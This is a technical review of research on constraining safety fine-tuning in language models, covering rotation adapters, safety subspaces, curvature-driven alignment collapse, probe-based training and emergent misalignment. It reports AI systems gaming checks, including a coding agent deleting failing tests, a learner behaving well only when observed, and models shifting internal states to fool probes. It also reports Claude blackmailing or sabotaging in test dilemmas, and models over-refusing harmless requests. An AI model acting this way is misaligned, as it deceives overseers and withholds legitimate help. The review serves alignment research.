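No published work appears to test OFT on refusal training, so the case for using it there depends on results from other tasks. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compares how different adapters affect safety and covers LoRA, (IA)³ and two prompt-training methods, but not OFT. Related methods have been tested on preference training, unlearning and concept removal, but most of them change OFT in ways that make the effect of rotation hard to isolate.

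The nearest test on preferences uses RoPO, which Yang, Jia and colleagues introduced in *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) and developed further in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025). RoPO trains a rotation with the DPO loss but also lets each neuron's weight vector change length, so it preserves the angles between these vectors but not the singular values of the weight matrix. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B was trained on eight common-sense tasks and then on general preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rather than people judged the answers.

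| Training | Win rate against GPT-4 | Common-sense accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.4 | 85.0 |
| DPO, all weights | 11.6 | 83.8 |
| DPO with LoRA | 9.4 | 85.0 |
| RoPO | 13.7 | 85.4 |

RoPO learned the preferences best and lost no accuracy on the old tasks, but ordinary DPO lost only 1.2 points, so there was little forgetting to prevent. The comparison with DoRA is more informative, because DoRA also separates the length of the weight vectors from their direction but does not restrict the change in direction to a rotation. On the same win-rate measure, RoPO reached 13.7 percent on Llama 3 and 11.4 percent on Mistral 7B, compared with 11.2 and 10.0 percent for DoRA, so the rotation itself seems to help. The main tests cover instruction following, mathematics and common-sense questions, but not refusal.

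*Rotation Control Unlearning* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 2 7B to stop answering questions about invented authors. The method replaced W with (I + BA)W, where BA is a low-rank matrix, and used a penalty to make BA nearly skew-symmetric, so that I + BA is approximately a rotation when BA is small. After three rounds of unlearning, accuracy on new questions about the invented authors fell from 90.0 to 17.5 percent, while accuracy on the facts to be kept went from 85.8 to 85.6 percent.

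That retention is weak evidence about rotations, because a separate detector decides how strongly to apply the edit to each question and can switch it off for unrelated ones. Tests with parts of the method removed are more useful. On a set of science questions, accuracy on the questions to be forgotten was 31.9 percent after five rounds when ordinary addition replaced the multiplication, compared with 10.3 percent for the full method. Without the skew-symmetry penalty, the model forgot almost nothing. This is surprising, since removing a penalty only widens the choice of updates, and it may mean the other settings suited only the complete method.

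Sun, Yu and colleagues used an exact rotation to remove unwanted concepts from image generators. Their method finds the rotation that moves the target concept's outputs closest to those of a harmless substitute while keeping other concepts' outputs close to their original values. Singular value decomposition computes this rotation without repeated training steps, and the method can remove 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds. It removed the targets and preserved other concepts better than earlier methods. But it needs a sample of the concepts to preserve, because a rotation alone does not protect them, as the cat experiment showed.

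Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, use nearly the same calculation to change facts in language models one after another. Repeated additive edits can increase a matrix's overall size and its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest non-zero singular value. Their method instead multiplies the matrix by a rotation, which changes neither number, so both stay fixed after any number of edits. On three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, it improved editing performance by 12 percent over existing methods, including AlphaEdit, and kept about 96 percent of general ability. It also needs a sample of the knowledge to preserve. To show that the two numbers stay fixed, Xu and colleagues multiplied a weight matrix by a series of random rotations. Large random rotations would almost certainly ruin a model's answers, so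 keeping both numbers fixed doesn't guarantee that an edit has left the model's abilities intact.

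## Whether safety and capability occupy separate directions

Most constraints on safety edits are based on the assumption that a model can become safer by moving in directions that matter little for its other abilities. A stronger version is that a small, fixed subspace governs safety and nothing else, so a developer could find it once and protect it or confine training to it. Most research examines ordinary fine-tuning that damages safety, so the directions to protect are those that matter for safety. OGPSA and NSPO instead protect capability from safety training.

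### Evidence that safety is concentrated

Several results suggest that safety depends on only a few directions. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) cites two from 2024. Arditi and colleagues found "refusal directions" whose removal makes aligned models answer harmful requests, and Wei and colleagues found that low-rank changes can degrade safety. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank-one adapters were enough to teach refusal.

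*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the Fisher information matrix to measure how concentrated the sensitivity of the model's predictions was. It added up the sensitivity over the 64 strongest directions in each part of the model. The single strongest direction accounted for 49 percent of the total for refusals and 27 percent for science questions.

However, an ability concentrated in a few directions may share them with other abilities. If a single direction controlled both refusal and instruction following, a rank-one safety edit could still damage instruction following.

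### Looking for a safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety and capability occupy separate directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and took the singular value decomposition of the difference. The left singular vectors with the largest singular values span the candidate safety subspace. If these vectors are the columns of U, then P = UUᵀ keeps the part of any other update that lies in the subspace, and I − P removes it. As in OrthAlign, P multiplies the update on the left, so the subspace consists of output directions.

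They then fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. A subspace specific to safety should preserve the harmful update much better than the mathematical one. For comparison, they projected the updates onto random singular vectors from the same decomposition. The table shows the results when they kept a quarter of the directions. Mathematics is the percentage correct on GSM8K, and harmfulness is a judge's average score from 1 to 5.

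| Model | Measure | Aligned model | Random quarter | Top quarter | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mathematics | 13 | 16 | 21 | 36 |
| | Harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.11 | 3.29 | 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Mathematics | 47 | 50 | 53 | 61 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Mathematics | 61 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | 74 | 75 | 74 | 81 |
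| | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.56 | 2.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mathematics | 20 | 23 | 24 | 30 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |

For both updates, projecting onto the top directions usually preserved more of the effect than projecting onto random directions, although the projected updates were about the same size. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that weight changes in the top directions have large effects on behaviour of any kind. On Llama 2 7B, however, the gap was larger for harmfulness than for mathematics. The top directions preserved 36 percent of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10 percent for random directions. For the gain in mathematics, the shares were 40 and 30 percent. The top directions may therefore favour harmful behaviour somewhat, but they are far from specific to it.

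Ponkshe and colleagues next tested whether they could remove harmfulness without losing mathematical ability. They fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful data, then removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing the top directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. Projecting single layers of one Qwen model did not separate the two either, and the same pattern appeared in a small Llama model trained for safety with DPO.

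They also compared the main directions of different updates, on a scale from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 for identical ones. Two random subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, one with 100 dimensions and the other with 200, would score about 0.05. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap most, because they push safety in opposite directions. But the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. This is weaker evidence than the projections because harmful training does not have to reverse the changes that alignment made. Lee and colleagues showed that harmful training could remove refusals through layers they had not frozen. The mathematics and harmful updates also started from the same aligned model, which could have increased their overlap.

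The last test compared the models' internal states on mathematics prompts and two sets of harmful prompts, with 5,000 prompts in each set. The main directions of all three sets overlapped more than chance would predict, and the two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with mathematics. But main directions can coincide even when the states are easy to tell apart. For example, if mathematics prompts produce the states (10, 0) and (−10, 0), and harmful prompts produce (10, 1) and (−10, 1), both sets vary mainly along the first axis, so they have the same main direction, but the second entry separates them perfectly.

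### What the tests leave standing

The projection tests weaken the case for methods that rely on the main directions of an alignment update being specific to safety, such as Safe LoRA, which projects a customer's finished adapter onto an alignment subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that adding or removing a direction in a model's internal states can control refusal, but they reject the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes safety and can be edited without affecting usefulness.

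They repeated the weight tests with base models that they had fine-tuned only on safe answers, which should isolate safety better. But this training had limited success. Llama 2 7B still scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for the aligned model, so its update may be weak evidence about safety.

The tests also do not rule out NSPO's assumption, which concerns input directions that ordinary text hardly uses, not the main output directions of an update. OGPSA requires only that some of the safety gradient lie outside the plane of its two capability gradients, not that a safety subspace exist. Partial entanglement therefore slows safety training but does not prevent it.

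Freezing depends more on finding a stable set of safety weights. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran each of four published methods for locating such weights on ten safety datasets. For three of the methods, the components selected for all ten datasets usually made up between 28% and 72% of those selected for at least one. The researchers could not reproduce the safety layers that SPPFT freezes.

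This measure is strict. If each of ten datasets selected 100 weights, 60 of them common to all ten and 40 unique to that dataset, the overlap would be only 60/460, or 0.13. Li and colleagues got a more informative result when they removed the components that also mattered for ordinary requests. For a method that selects neurons in Llama 2 7B, the overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16, which suggests that much of the original overlap was not specific to safety.

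How separate safety and capability appear also depends on the coordinates used to describe the model. Kim and colleagues found that freezing combinations of weights protected refusals better than freezing individual weights. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* reports that safety directions become easy to separate in the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each of the model's internal states using a few features from a large set.

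### How training can curve into sensitive directions

Even if a developer finds the right directions, a training run that starts orthogonal to them may not stay that way. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this explains why harmless fine-tuning can damage safety. They treat refusal as a skill and measure its loss by the fall in the log-probability of safe answers. Near an aligned model that already performs the skill perfectly, a small weight change Δθ causes a loss of about

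½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix for that skill. The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace.

If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, it should hardly touch that subspace. With 1,000 sensitive directions among 7 billion weights, on average only about one seven-millionth of the squared movement would fall inside it. Real fine-tuning often does far more damage than this suggests. Springer and colleagues attribute the damage to three properties, which together make up their Alignment Instability Condition:

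- A few directions account for nearly all of the skill's sensitivity, and each has high curvature.
- The fine-tuning gradient is initially almost orthogonal to those directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns later steps towards them.

After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−tg + (t²/2)Hg,

where g is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The first term avoids the sensitive directions if g does, but the second term may not.

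Suppose a model has a sensitive weight x and a free weight y, both starting at 0, and the fine-tuning loss is −y − xy. The initial gradient is (0, −1), so training first changes only y. As y grows, training starts to raise x as well. When y reaches 0.1, for example, the gradient is about (−0.1, −1). After a short time t, y is about t and x is about t²/2. If the safety loss is 5x², it has risen by about 1.25t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the increase by about 16.

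Springer and colleagues derive the same fourth-power growth as a general lower bound on the damage. The bound depends on the curvature of the sensitive directions and on γ, which measures how strongly the fine-tuning loss bends training towards them. However, the proof has a gap because its formula for the safety loss has an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The bound therefore does not follow without further assumptions. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic.

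### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Some of this concentration is unavoidable, since a matrix built from 100 gradients has rank at most 100. The comparison by Guo and colleagues is more informative because they used 100 examples for both safety and science questions.

In the main experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets, including dialogue summaries, bad medical advice and openly harmful answers. For each resulting model, they calculated an overlap score, which is ΔθᵀFΔθ after a random projection to a manageable size. When training changed all the weights, models trained on harmful data or bad advice had higher scores than models trained on harmless data. But a set of ordinary instructions, which other researchers had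 selected for its ability to break safety, made Llama much more harmful while producing a score similar to that of harmless data. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness.

These results support the idea that movement in sensitive directions damages safety, but they do not show that curvature caused the movement. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ, which they consider to require too much computation, or test whether damage grows with the fourth power of time. Training also did not always cause harm. Training all of Qwen's weights on 100 mathematics problems raised its harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42, but training Llama on them with LoRA only changed its score from 1.11 to 1.10.

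Guo and colleagues offer indirect support. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 ordinary examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. The model then gave unsafe answers to 53 to 67 percent of harmful requests, depending on how they measured conflict, compared with 76 percent after training on random examples. Selecting examples by their gradients at the start therefore prevented only a small part of the damage.

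First-order methods remain in use. *ASCENT* (2026), for example, estimates the change in a safety score from the gradient alone and derives the low-rank update that most improves this estimate within a size limit.

### The narrow safety basin

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about orthogonal updates. They define the alignment direction as the aligned model's weights minus the base model's, and compare it with the direction in which harmful fine-tuning moves the weights. The table shows how far they could move each model's weights before the model became unsafe.

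| Model | Limit along the alignment direction | Limit along the harmful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 |

Yang and colleagues call this shape a narrow safety basin. The harmful direction is almost orthogonal to the alignment direction, so their method, AsFT, penalizes the part of the update orthogonal to the alignment direction by adding λ times its squared size to the fine-tuning loss. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to classify news, with harmful examples making up 10 percent of the data. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 43.1 percent of harmful requests after ordinary training, 12.2 percent with Safe LoRA and 7.6 percent with AsFT. Accuracy on the news task was 88.3, 84.8 and 87.8 percent, respectively.

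The basin is compatible with the work on sensitive directions because the alignment direction is not a sensitive one. It resembles the floor of a valley, and the sensitive directions lead up the sides. Not all directions orthogonal to the alignment direction are dangerous. Random directions are almost orthogonal to it, and earlier work found that aligned models stay safe when their weights move a moderate distance along them. The harmful direction is dangerous because training on harmful answers selected it.

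AsFT may work mainly by keeping the whole update small. The cosine between the harmful and alignment directions was about 0.0006. If the method uses a single alignment direction, as this measurement does, then more than 99.9999 percent of the squared length of an update in the harmful direction is orthogonal to the alignment direction, and penalizing the orthogonal part is almost the same as penalizing any movement. In an ablation, Yang and colleagues instead penalized movement along the alignment direction and found no benefit, but that penalty would affect almost none of the update. A better control would penalize the whole update.

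The projection tests also make it doubtful that the alignment direction is special. When Ponkshe and colleagues confined harmful updates to the main alignment directions, the models became more harmful than when they confined the updates to random subspaces of the same dimension.

### Protecting capability from safety training

The curvature argument does not depend on which ability is called safety, so it could also apply when safety training damages capability. However, Springer and colleagues' theorem describes ordinary training whose first gradient is orthogonal to the sensitive directions, whereas OGPSA and NSPO project every gradient. In the example with x and y, removing the x part of every plain gradient step would keep x at 0, no matter how strongly the loss curved.

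An exact null space would prevent curvature from harming behaviour on the recorded sample, but NSPO's null space is only approximate. Springer and colleagues list NSPO among methods that try to avoid safety-sensitive directions, but it protects ordinary abilities.

OGPSA is more exposed, because a step orthogonal to the capability gradient can still raise the capability loss if that loss curves upwards along the step. In the earlier two-weight example, the capability gradient was (2, 0) and the projected safety step was (0, −0.4), so the capability loss did not change to first order. But if the loss has a curvature of 10 along the second weight, the step raises it by ½ × 10 × 0.4² = 0.8. The unprojected step, (0.3, −0.4), would have raised it by 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so projection prevents less than half of the increase.

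How much this matters depends on how fragile capability is. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 or 5,000 ordinary instructions and measured its safety and knowledge. They compared training all the weights against LoRA and against ASAM, which looks for solutions where the loss is less sensitive to small weight changes.

| Training | Unsafe answers, 100 examples (%) | Unsafe answers, 5,000 examples (%) | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
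|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 75.4 | 71.2 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| ASAM | 63.3 | 68.5 | 59.6 | 35.9 |
| LoRA | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.2 | 65.3 |

The original model gave unsafe answers to 6.2 percent of harmful requests and scored 68.6 on MMLU. Training all the weights on 100 examples removed most of its safety but lowered its MMLU score by only about 14 points. Capability broke down more slowly than safety in this test, but after 5,000 examples the MMLU score was close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The LoRA runs used four times the learning rate of full training, well below the ratio of about ten that usually works best, so lighter training may explain some of their advantage.

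Refusal can be learned in very few directions, and capability usually tolerates a small disturbance, which should help safety training. But capability includes many skills and is sensitive to changes in more directions, so a few reference gradients are less likely to cover them. No study described here has measured how strongly a safety loss bends training towards capability-sensitive directions.

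### Small steps and refreshed subspaces

One response to the curvature problem is to take small steps and recompute the protected subspace often. Springer and colleagues make an exception for projections that continuously follow the sensitive subspace. Sun and colleagues found that OGPSA lost most of its benefit when the subspace was not recomputed.

Small steps alone do not prevent capability loss from rising if the subspace stays fixed. In the two-weight example, ten steps of (0, −0.04) end at the same point as one step of (0, −0.4), so the capability loss still rises by 0.8. Recomputing the subspace changes the path, because after the first small step the capability gradient is (2, −0.4) instead of (2, 0), and the next projection therefore removes a slightly different part of the safety gradient.

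If the safety gradient stays at (−3, 4) and the subspace is refreshed before each of the ten steps, the capability loss rises by only about 0.02, but the safety loss falls by about 0.5 instead of 1.6. Refreshing prevents most of the damage to capability partly by blocking changes that would have improved safety.

OGPSA refreshes less often than this. In supervised training, it computes the subspace about eight times. If the weights moved the same distance in a straight line and the curvature stayed constant, the second-order damage would be about one eighth of the damage with a fixed subspace. In DPO, OGPSA refreshes every five steps, so the fraction should be smaller still for a run of similar length. Second-order damage is therefore a reason to refresh often and stop training early, but not to abandon projection.

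Mixing ordinary examples into the training data can restore lost ability, but a refresh cannot, because OGPSA also removes the part of the safety gradient that would restore it.

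## Whether constraints block shortcut solutions

Safety training can teach a model several kinds of shortcut. The model may refuse every request that looks risky, including harmless ones. It may satisfy a detector while continuing the behaviour the detector measures. It may also learn a rule that holds only in situations like its training examples, so it does well on similar tests and badly elsewhere.

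A constraint could block a shortcut by preventing training from changing the weights or directions that the shortcut needs. Gradient routing did something like this in Cloud and colleagues' grid experiment, where ordinary reward training had taught a learner to avoid ghosts only when it was observed. But a constraint could instead prevent a model from learning careful judgment while still letting it learn a cruder rule.

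### Refusing everything that looks risky

Suppose a model represents each request with two numbers, x₁ for alarming words and x₂ for harmful intent. A request for help with an attack is (1, 1), and a question about the history of warfare is (1, 0). The model refuses when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above 0.5, and both weights start at 0. Training on harmful requests alone raises the two weights equally, because both inputs are always 1. Once the weights reach (1, 1), the history question scores 1 and the model refuses it too.

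A limit on rank does not prevent this, because the shortcut and the better rule both have rank one. The better rule, with weights (0, 2), ignores alarming words and refuses based on intent alone. If good judgment also requires several kinds of response, such as a warning or partial help, it may need a higher rank than a flat refusal does, and a very low limit would then favour the shortcut.

The null-space condition can prevent the shortcut only if the sample of ordinary text contains the right examples. If the sample includes the history question, w₁ cannot change and training arrives at (0, 2). If it contains only algebra problems, which score (0, 0), both weights can change and the model learns to refuse the history question. NSPO's sample consisted of common-sense, mathematics and code data, which probably include few harmless requests that sound dangerous. A developer could also add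 the history question to the training data as a request the model should answer, which would discourage the shortcut without any constraint.

Results on real models are mixed. LoRA avoided most of the needless refusals that lowered Llama's MMLU score under full training, but at the much higher learning rate Sun and colleagues used, it often did more damage than full training. MMLU also detects only the crudest over-refusal, because few of its questions sound dangerous. A test of harmless requests that contain alarming words would be more informative. The edits compared should refuse equally many harmful requests, since a weaker edit refuses less of everything.

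### Training on a probe's score

A probe is a small classifier that estimates a property of a model's output, such as toxicity, from the model's internal states. Developers can use the probe's score to train the model as well as to monitor it, but the model may then learn to get better scores without becoming less toxic.

In October 2025, Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried this on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, in a version without safety training. They trained each probe on 500 of the model's answers, with toxicity labels from a separate text classifier. They then used the probes in two ways, both with LoRA:

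- For DPO, the model wrote five answers to each toxic comment. The answer with the lowest probe score became the preferred one, and the answer with the highest became the dispreferred one.
- For supervised training, the model learned to predict the toxic comments themselves, and the probe's toxicity estimate was an extra term in the loss. The aim was to learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic.

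The table shows the percentage of toxic answers to 100 new comments, which was 22 or 23 before training. It also shows the AUC of two other sets of probes on the trained model, which is the chance that a probe scores a toxic answer above a non-toxic one (0.5 for guessing). Wehner and Fritz trained the held-out probes beforehand and never used them as a signal, and they trained the fresh probes on the finished model.

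| Training | Toxic answers (%) | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier picks the pairs | 11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

DPO with probes cut toxicity by more than a third, and fresh probes could still detect most of the remaining toxicity. The supervised penalty hardly helped, as the difference between 38 and 35 percent is only three answers. Making the penalty up to a thousand times stronger did not reliably lower toxicity either. The single probe used in supervised training had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 for the same kind of probe after training without a penalty. A fresh probe reached 0.973, so the model still represented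 toxicity clearly, in slightly different directions. A developer who relied on the old probe would have underestimated how detectable toxicity was.

Surprisingly, DPO with the text classifier made toxicity harder for probes to detect than DPO with probes did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to separate answers by their probe scores encourages the model to keep the features that the probes use. A more mundane explanation is that the model trained with the text classifier gave the fewest toxic answers, which left fewer examples for training and testing a new probe. With one run per setting, it is hard to choose between these explanations. The text classifier also measured toxicity in every run, which may explain the small lead of the model trained with it.

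### What a reward does not pass back

The two methods also differ in how the probe affects the gradient. In the supervised version, the loss includes p(h), the probe's output for the internal state h. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights θ includes the term (∂p/∂h)(∂h/∂θ). Training can therefore reduce the probe's contribution to the loss by shifting h, even if the model's words stay the same.

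In reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, a probe's score affects only the advantage A of a finished answer y. The answer contributes A∇log π(y|x) to the update, with A treated as a constant, so the update would be identical if a person had given the answers the same scores. DPO is similar because the probe only picks the preference pairs.

Using the probe's score only as a reward therefore removes the direct pressure to change the internal states behind a given answer. But training still reinforces answers that score well, including any that the probe scores wrongly, and the internal states can change as a side effect of the model learning to write different answers.

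Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, dealt with the drift by running their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. They trained Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct its own false claims. Their full system, which also flags doubtful claims and inserts corrections as the model writes, reduced hallucinations by 58 percent. The trained model by itself accounted for 10 of those percentage points. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 for the original, so it did not get there by saying less, which would be the equivalent of blanket refusal. The reward probes also picked good corrections about as often from the trained model's internal states as from the original's.

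Probes have also worked as a penalty against cheating. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent based on Qwen3-8B that could pass its tests honestly or by cheating, for example by deleting a test its code failed. Adding a strong probe penalty to GRPO cut the share of passing solutions that involved cheating from 82–91 percent to 1–5 percent. The agent still produced honest, correct solutions, and the probe stayed accurate as the agent changed.

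Jiang and colleagues labeled every attempt to cheat as cheating, whether or not it succeeded, and this choice made a large difference. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful cheating recognized attempts with an AUC of 0.13 to 0.65, compared with 0.96 to 0.998 for detectors trained on all attempts. Used as a penalty, a detector trained only on successful cheating would have left many failed attempts unpunished.

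*Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* reports a small experiment that tests more directly whether a tighter constraint prevents a model from learning a rule that holds only on the training distribution. The experiment used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B so that a probe could detect its deception more easily. Detection improved on new examples of the role-playing task used in training but got worse on deception in other settings. Lowering the rank from 64 to 32 recovered some but never all of the lost generalization. The experiment covered only one model and one main training task, but it suggests that limiting rank can weaken this kind of shortcut without blocking it.

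### Small updates with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found more misalignment when the update had a lower rank, so a small update can still have a broad effect. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of code with unmarked security flaws and then asked it eight general questions unrelated to code. Misaligned answers made up 10.4 percent of the total at rank 1, 7.4 percent at rank 8, 5.1 percent at rank 32 and 1.3 percent at rank 64. After full training, the figure was about 0.3 percent.

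They explain this as a shortcut. The original model already has a direction in its internal states associated with a misaligned persona, and moving along it makes insecure code somewhat more likely. Full training has enough capacity to learn the coding habit separately. A rank-one adapter has little, so training it shifts the model along the persona direction, which also affects its answers on everything else.

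Some of their evidence supports this account. The share of misaligned answers stayed below 1 percent at every checkpoint of the full training run, so the model did not adopt the persona first and drop it later. Full training also used twice LoRA's learning rate, although about one tenth of LoRA's rate is usually best, so the LoRA models became more misaligned despite lighter training. Their measurement of the loss is less convincing, because moving the original model towards the persona lowered the loss on secure code about 70 percent as fast as on insecure code.

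The pattern does not hold everywhere. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed little misalignment from insecure code at any rank. Full training on openly bad medical advice made about 22 percent of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned, and other researchers have found that full training on insecure code misaligns GPT-4o. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026), misalignment rose with rank instead. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces, then scored the misalignment of its worst answers to ordinary image questions from 0 to 100. The average score was 39 at rank 8 and 71 at rank 128.

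Gulati and Raval set LoRA's scaling constant α equal to the rank, which cancels the usual division by the rank. Early updates would then grow with the rank, so some of the increase may come from stronger training. Even so, the score of 39 at rank 8, like the insecure-code result, supports the view that an update's size is a poor guide to how many situations it will affect. A rank-one safety edit might extend careful behaviour to new situations, or it might extend refusals to harmless ones.

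### Removing a concept during training

If a model takes a shortcut through a known concept, a developer can try to make that concept useless during training. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) did this with concept ablation fine-tuning, which uses interpretability tools to find directions in the model's internal states that represent unwanted concepts. During training, the method projects these directions out of each internal state, so later layers receive nothing along them. Because movement along these directions can no longer lower the loss, training does not push the model to use them. The developer stops removing the directions when training ends.

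According to Drake and Eberstadt, this method cut emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold on Mistral Small 24B. Their own version removes one direction, the difference between the average internal states for misaligned and aligned answers. With a rank-32 adapter, it reduced misaligned answers from 4.75 to 1.6 percent, while removing a random direction left them at 4.4 percent. The model still learned most of the training task, as 8.0 percent of its code was insecure, compared with 10.4 percent when they removed a random direction. They trained one model per setting.

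A related intervention increased misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice. During training, Drake and Eberstadt steered the 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona by subtracting a fixed multiple of the persona direction from its internal states. Without steering, 24.2 percent of the model's answers to the general questions were misaligned, compared with 49.7 percent with steering. The increase appeared in all three training runs. Steering along random directions gave 15.5 to 19.4 percent. They conclude that removing the persona direction helps when the persona is a shortcut to a task that isn't openly harmful, but can do harm when the persona is part of the solution.

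However, steering subtracts a fixed amount along a direction, and training can compensate for that. Suppose the model needs a component of 1 along the persona direction to fit the bad advice, and steering subtracts 4. Training can raise the component to 5, where it remains when the steering stops. Concept ablation uses projection, which deletes the component whatever its size, so producing more of it would gain nothing. The result is therefore a strong warning about steering, but only weak evidence that concept ablation would fail on the same data.

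The method in *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) has a different weakness, which appears with longer training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose 20 sparse-autoencoder features in layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause misalignment in a normal model and reduce it in a misaligned one. While fine-tuning the model on bad advice, they penalized any movement of these features in the misaligned direction, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. This reduced emergent misalignment by 93 percent, averaged over six kinds of training data. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model gave the intended bad advice about 4 percent less often. Penalizing random features, or features picked only because they had changed a lot, worked less well or not at all.

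Those results came from one pass over the data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after the twentieth, so later layers weren't needed to bring it back. Restoring the original model's states at layer 20 while the model wrote its answers eliminated the misalignment, which means the cause was in that layer or an earlier one. They then found new features there that could control misalignment, and penalizing these along with the original 20 features kept it lower. Training seems to have used directions that the first penalty did not cover, just as it used other layers in Lee and colleagues' freezing tests.

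### Changing the examples instead

Changing the data can make a shortcut less useful without restricting the update. Drake and Eberstadt tried inoculation prompting, where the training prompts presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise the user had requested. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75 percent to zero, a better result than removing the persona direction, but the model also learned less of the insecure coding. On Llama, however, Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their penalty gave a better balance than inoculation.

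The clearest evidence about rules that hold only on the training distribution comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. The tests gave the model a goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows the model's average rate of misbehavior across these tests.

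| Training data | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| None added | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions (30 million tokens) | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasoning | 3 |
| The same, with more examples (85 million tokens) | 1 |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas (3 million tokens) | 1 |

Every example in the first added dataset showed the assistant behaving well in a situation much like the test, yet misbehaviour fell by only a third. Adding explicit reasoning about ethics reduced it far more. But even when training on similar dilemmas nearly eliminated the behaviour on the test, it did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits of a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues point out that such training is risky because it hides a warning sign without fixing much of the underlying problem.

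The advice data was much less like the test, because in it a user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses what to do, whereas in the test the model has to act. Training on the advice data matched the best test result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better than the others on an automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered more than the change of setting. Normally, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19 percent, hardly better than with no added data.

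These comparisons varied the data, so they don't show whether confining the update would have made training on similar dilemmas generalize better. There is little reason to expect that it would, because a model that behaves well only in dilemmas like the test may keep all its other abilities, and a constraint designed to protect those abilities would then block nothing. To catch the problem, a developer needs an audit whose situations differ from the training examples and that wasn't used to choose those examples. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their own remedy would stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating.

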